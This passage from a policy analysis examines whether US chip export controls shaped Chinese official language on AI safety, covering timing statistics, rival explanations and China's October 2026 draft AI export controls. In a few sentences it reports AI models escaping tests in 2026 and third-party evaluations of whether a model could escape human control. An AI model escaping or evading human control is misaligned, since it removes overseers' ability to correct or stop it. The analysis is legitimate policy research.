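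| Closeness to the frontier (Lu) | More safety language as Chinese models catch up | The UN speech of 2023 and the first TC260 framework came while China was behind |
| Summits and leadership of developing countries | Statements timed and worded for foreigners | The Third Plenum clause, which the party wrote for its own officials |
| Advocacy by senior scientists | Official wording that follows scientists' papers | Scientists had warned for years before officials took up the subject |
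| New models and accidents | Changes soon after a breakthrough, about the dangers it revealed | The first framework described self-copying AI nearly two years before the escapes of 2026 |

### How well the rival explanations fit

Singer and Sheehan think Chinese leaders decide how strictly to regulate AI based on the standing of Chinese technology and the health of the economy. In 2021, when the party was cracking down on technology companies, both looked strong. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4%. After ChatGPT's release, both looked weak and regulators eased off. DeepSeek's R1 model restored confidence in the technology in January 2025, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. The two conditions had not diverged since 2017, so the theory gives no clear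 forecast for 2025 and 2026.

The early signs of tightening mostly concerned secrecy. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its employees gave up their passports. When version 2.0 of the safety framework came out that September, Geopolitechs still found the CAC in no hurry to write new binding rules.

Stricter rules followed in 2026. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees a shift from broad principles to detailed requirements in the new rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI. The national standards administration (国家标准委, 2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic safety requirements for agents. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that by December officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. The cycle therefore explains binding rules fairly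 well, although they lag it by about a year. It explains less well why officials talked about losing control of AI in 2023 and 2024, when they were loosening the rules.

In the DigiChina forum on Xi's 2026 keynote, Xiaomeng Lu attributes the change in official language to the progress of Chinese models. While the models lagged, she writes, decision-makers saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing recognised that a credible world leader has to engage with fears that other countries share.

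Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows why having models close to the frontier might also make officials more cautious at home. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the model was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change as such models closed the gap. No Chinese company had a comparable model to release in 2023.

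If Lu is right that Chinese officials worry more about dangerous models as their own companies catch up, American chip controls that hold those companies back would also delay that worry.

Foreign summits explain the statements of 2023 better than the chip controls do. Singer and colleagues describe how the Bletchley summit introduced Chinese scientists and officials to the new British and American safety institutes, after which several Chinese groups competed to become the national counterpart. But China did not only copy other countries. In January 2025 France and India announced institutes without discussing whether people could keep advanced AI under control, while China's association, launched the next month, returned to catastrophic risk.

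China's wish to lead developing countries explains less of the safety language. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives four specialists' accounts of Chinese AI policy around that July's conference. It reports that the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, held earlier that month, drew more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own capacity first. A state that wants those governments' support has good reason to offer training and computing power, as Xi did, but little reason to bring up loss of control.

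Scientists' advocacy cannot by itself explain why officials changed their language when they did, because Chinese experts have worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. Geopolitechs also wrote in 2025 that academic debates had limited influence on policy. Advocacy better explains the content of the official language. Xue Lan, whose committee called for human control of AI in 2021, was also the lead drafter of a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good. He and his colleagues probably gave officials ideas and phrases to use once something else had made the subject urgent.

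New models and accidents often made the subject urgent. The Politburo first promoted general AI five months after ChatGPT, and held its second study session on AI three months after R1. TC260's examples of models escaping from tests in 2026 closely resemble real incidents. Of the five explanations, new models and accidents best explain the details in the frameworks, but they do not explain Xi's January 2026 warning about technology going out of control, which came before Mythos and that summer's escapes.

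### Why the dates prove little

The dates seem at first to suggest that Beijing was responding to the controls. The table pairs eight changes in American policy with the next major Chinese statement on AI safety. It leaves out the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which changed little for China.

| American change | Direction | Next major Chinese statement | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls, 7 October 2022 | Tighter | Ethics paper for a UN meeting | 40 |
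| Second round, 17 October 2023 | Tighter | Xi's initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum | 1 |
| Third round, 2 December 2024 | Tighter | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | 50 |
| Diffusion rule, 13 January 2025 | Tighter | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | 8 |
| H20 restriction, 9 April 2025 | Tighter | Politburo study session | 16 |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Looser | Action Plan, at WAIC | Under 30 |
| H200 rule, 15 January 2026 | Looser | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | 15 |
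| Remote-access rule, 15 November 2026 | Tighter | Xi at the Shenzhen summit | 4 |

Six of the eight changes came less than 30 days before a major statement, but chance could easily produce that result. If Chinese officials made eight major statements a year at random, independent times, a 30-day period would contain an average of 8 × 30/365, or about 0.66, statements. The probability of no statements in that period would be e^−0.66, or about 52%, so at least one would fall in the 30 days after any given date about 48% of the time. Counting the 30 days before the date as well raises the figure to about 73%.

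With eight American changes, luck alone would produce about four matches on average, and six or more about one time in eight. Statements were probably more frequent than eight a year in 2025 and 2026. At twelve a year, each change would have a 63% chance of a match, and six or more of the eight would match more than a third of the time. The result also depends on which statements count as major, and a researcher who already believes in a connection can easily find one more to include.

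The occasions for the safety statements further weaken the case that the controls explain the change. In six of the eight rows, the statement came at an international meeting, such as Davos or WAIC, whose date was unrelated to chips. The other two came at Politburo study sessions, and the leadership had probably begun preparing one of these before the H20 restriction. Safety statements also followed both when the controls were tightened and when they were loosened. If the controls had caused the change in language, these opposite moves should have had different effects.

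OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls the two events "dual shocks" for Chinese AI developers. It also reports that Chinese commentators asked why breakthroughs like ChatGPT were not happening in China, five years after the government launched its AI plan. Both shocks made China look weak, and both came before almost every text that could be used to measure their effects. Comparing Chinese statements from before and after October 2022 therefore cannot separate the effects of the controls from those of ChatGPT.

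The weeks between the two events offer only a small test of the chip controls' effect. The deepfake rules were already in draft when the controls began, so only the ethics paper for the UN can serve as a test. The paper calls for human control, which is slight evidence that the chip controls alone did not make officials stop discussing safety. But diplomats may have written much of it before 7 October.

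### Weakness, scarce chips and open models

The controls may still have affected safety policy indirectly. If leaders believed the controls would cripple Chinese AI, officials who favoured growth would gain influence, and regulators would then demand less of companies.

Some evidence supports each step. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls had a modest impact, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody knew this in late 2022. The planning agency then gained a larger role in AI policy, and new regulations had to be assessed for their economic effects. The CAC softened its generative AI rules, and the government put off a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the mood in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

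But ChatGPT and the weak economy could have produced the same result without any controls. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese leaders more confident, even though BIS had announced its third round of controls in December 2024 and the diffusion rule in January 2025. This also suggests that the controls were not the main source of the sense of weakness. Chinese leaders seem to have judged China's position mostly by how its models compared with American ones.

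Even if the chip controls helped to loosen regulation, the rules that regulators relaxed were mainly about content. This indirect effect could therefore explain part of why the rules became less binding in 2023, but official concern about catastrophe did not fall.

At the 2026 conference, several Chinese developers described another indirect effect to Alvin Graylin, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on safety testing. They said Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. They would want more chips in any case, so their argument needs independent evidence, and some evidence from autumn 2026 counts against it. Thorbecke reports that although chips were still scarce, Tencent published an 81-page safety and capability report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess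 whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Scarcity may still have limited how much the companies tested.

The controls may have done more to encourage open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own chips, but they can also remove the safeguards. The controls could therefore have increased a risk that TC260 warns about without changing what officials say. The size of this effect is uncertain, since laboratory leaders told Graylin that their decisions about openness were mostly commercial.

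An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that tighter controls push Chinese firms closer to the state, because firms that lack resources depend more on the government and follow its priorities. This dependence could help safety by making it harder for firms to refuse tests for dangerous capabilities, but it could also harm safety by making it harder for them to resist pressure to catch up quickly.

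### Self-reliance and retaliation

China's clearest reaction to the chip controls is in its chip policy, and even there the controls strengthened a policy that already existed. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, traces the modern drive for self-reliance to 2018, when the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Within weeks, Xi warned top researchers that China would not get key technologies like chips by asking or paying for them.

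By July 2026 the effort had produced real but inferior alternatives. At WAIC, Huawei showed a system that links up to 8,192 of its AI chips, using their number and fast connections to make up for weaker individual chips. Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind the leading foreign ones. The best Chinese laboratories therefore still trained their models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware in other countries.

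When the United States loosened the controls, China held back most of the H200 chips that the United States had agreed to sell, rather than relaxing its own policy in return. Graylin explains that the effects of the controls are hard to reverse because Chinese companies keep a workaround once they have found it, and the United States can change its rules again at any time. Even a frightened government that wanted reassurance would hesitate to rely on an American licence.

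The clauses against technological blocs and "unilateral coercive measures" are also a clear reaction to the controls, and have appeared regularly in Chinese diplomacy since the controls' first year. Graylin found that by the summer of 2026, export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance.

China has also retaliated directly. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, and ten days later China's commerce ministry released several announcements of its own, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. In August 2026 the ministry tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods specifically to the United States, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities (2026). The ten-day gap is stronger evidence of a response than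 a similar gap in the table of safety statements would be, because the ministry was answering one trade restriction with another, while a speech about human control of AI is not an obvious answer to a rule about chips.

### China's draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions on exporting AI technology and justified them partly in the language of AI safety. The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. The ministries consulted the public on the draft, but exporters had to register planned transfers immediately.

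The proposed ban covers AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it also covers the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

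In published answers to questions (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said one purpose of the draft was to prevent technology from going out of control (技术失控) and spreading improperly. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities might obtain tools for attacking infrastructure, and said the measures would help keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase in July and, like the spokesperson, had mentioned both "inherent" and "derivative" risks.

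The safety rationale fits some of the items well. Automated malicious code is dangerous, and restricting who can obtain it is a sensible precaution. But an export ban would not stop a model from escaping its developers' control inside China. The rationale does not fit the solar technologies, which carry no risk of escaping human control and for which the ministry cited uses in defence and space. Their inclusion suggests that the ministries also wanted to protect industries in which China leads.

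The controls would place few limits on open-source AI. Technology that is already public would need no licence, and exports for open-source release would qualify for automatic licences. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, though installing such a model abroad would count as an export. Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its analysis that the controls were "not the end of open weight". If fear of uncontrolled AI had been the main motive, the ministries would probably have been stricter about models that anyone can download and alter.

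The spokesperson said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, and the ministries have indeed revised the catalogue several times since 2001. But in the same answers, the spokesperson noted that all major economies had export controls on such technologies and said that China was following international practice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition with Washington.

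An American restriction on models may have been a more immediate influence than the chip controls. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable, RANE reports. By 7 July Chinese officials had met domestic companies to discuss restricting exports of their own advanced models. Washington had withdrawn its order by then, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin (2026), but Beijing went ahead with a draft. The proposal came a month before the American rule on remote access to chips, so it was not a reply to it.

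Chinese analysts told the Global Times that the catalogue needed updating because China now exports technology as well as importing it. Their explanation is convincing, since a country needs export controls only when it has something that others want. The draft update therefore fits Singer and Sheehan's cycle, in which confidence leads to control, at least as well as it fits retaliation. It also offers easier terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives developing countries a reason to join.

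The draft is still the clearest case of official safety language supporting a measure in the rivalry with the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used safety concerns in much the same way in December 2024, when it cited AI-aided weapons as a reason to keep chips from China. Graylin notes that Beijing may be adopting the approach it condemns in Washington.

### What survives of the spiral model

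Official language on loss of control became more detailed through three rounds of chip controls, and Xi took up the subject himself. This contradicts the spiral model's simplest prediction, that officials would say less about catastrophic risk after each tightening. The evidence doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which pressure makes regulators more lenient. The softened rules of 2023 fit that version, but ChatGPT and the weak economy explain them at least as well.

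The prediction that officials would call AI safety an American pretext is also mostly wrong. Xi and Chen Yixin accused Washington of using national security, rather than AI safety, as a pretext. The closest match is the Foreign Ministry's "fearmongering" remark about Amodei's slowdown proposal, which came on the same day as TC260's latest warnings about dangerous AI.

The evidence better supports the prediction that *anquan* (安全) would come to mean secure supplies. Both the CAC's generative AI rules and TC260's frameworks use the word partly in this sense, but it has kept its other meanings. Pressure from the chip controls seems to have added supply security to what officials mean by *anquan* without removing their concern about dangerous AI.

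Chinese safety language never fell under the controls, so no one can yet test whether it would recover when they ease. The US has loosened the controls twice, but few chips entered China as a result, partly by Beijing's choice, so the loosenings hardly count as the reassurance recommended under the model. A delayed effect is even harder to test, because unless the length of the delay is specified in advance, any future decline in safety language could be counted as evidence for the theory.

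### What survives of the deterrence model

The prediction that tighter controls make China readier to talk has not been ruled out, but little evidence supports it. Chinese officials signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the second round of controls, and Xi called for coordination in Shenzhen four days after BIS announced the remote-access rule. In both cases, Beijing had good reasons to take part that were unrelated to chips. Bessent's claim that the American lead made China willing to talk is weak for the same reason.

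The evidence gives little support to the related prediction that pressure would move Chinese wording towards Washington's. TC260 warned about AI-aided weapons three months before BIS used the same danger to justify its third round of chip controls. Chinese and American texts did become more alike, but officials in both countries were reading the same research and watching the same models.

If deterrence explains the change, Beijing should also lose interest in safety when the pressure eases, but the available cases suggest otherwise. China published its Action Plan in the same month as the H20 reversal. Xi raised the risk of technology going out of control two weeks after the H200 rule, and in May 2026 Beijing agreed to a new dialogue while Washington was approving H200 sales. Most of the pressure remained, however, which weakens this evidence, since Beijing could have never felt secure enough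 to lose interest.

Washington has not offered relief from the controls in return for safety measures, so whether China would respond to such an offer is unknown. Graylin's contacts at WAIC suggest that it would attract attention. They most often asked for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also ranked high among their requests. However, they presented removal from the lists as a sign of good faith and did not offer safety measures in return. Private conversations like these are also weaker evidence of Beijing's position than an official text.

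Graylin proposes a trial in which Washington would conditionally remove a few non-sensitive companies from its lists, and the two countries would adopt mutually recognised safety tests and shared terms for AI incidents. This trial would test both models better than anything in the record so far. The spiral model predicts that Chinese cooperation on safety would grow after the removals, while the deterrence model predicts that it would fade or that Beijing would ask for more. If either happened, Washington could put the companies back on the lists.
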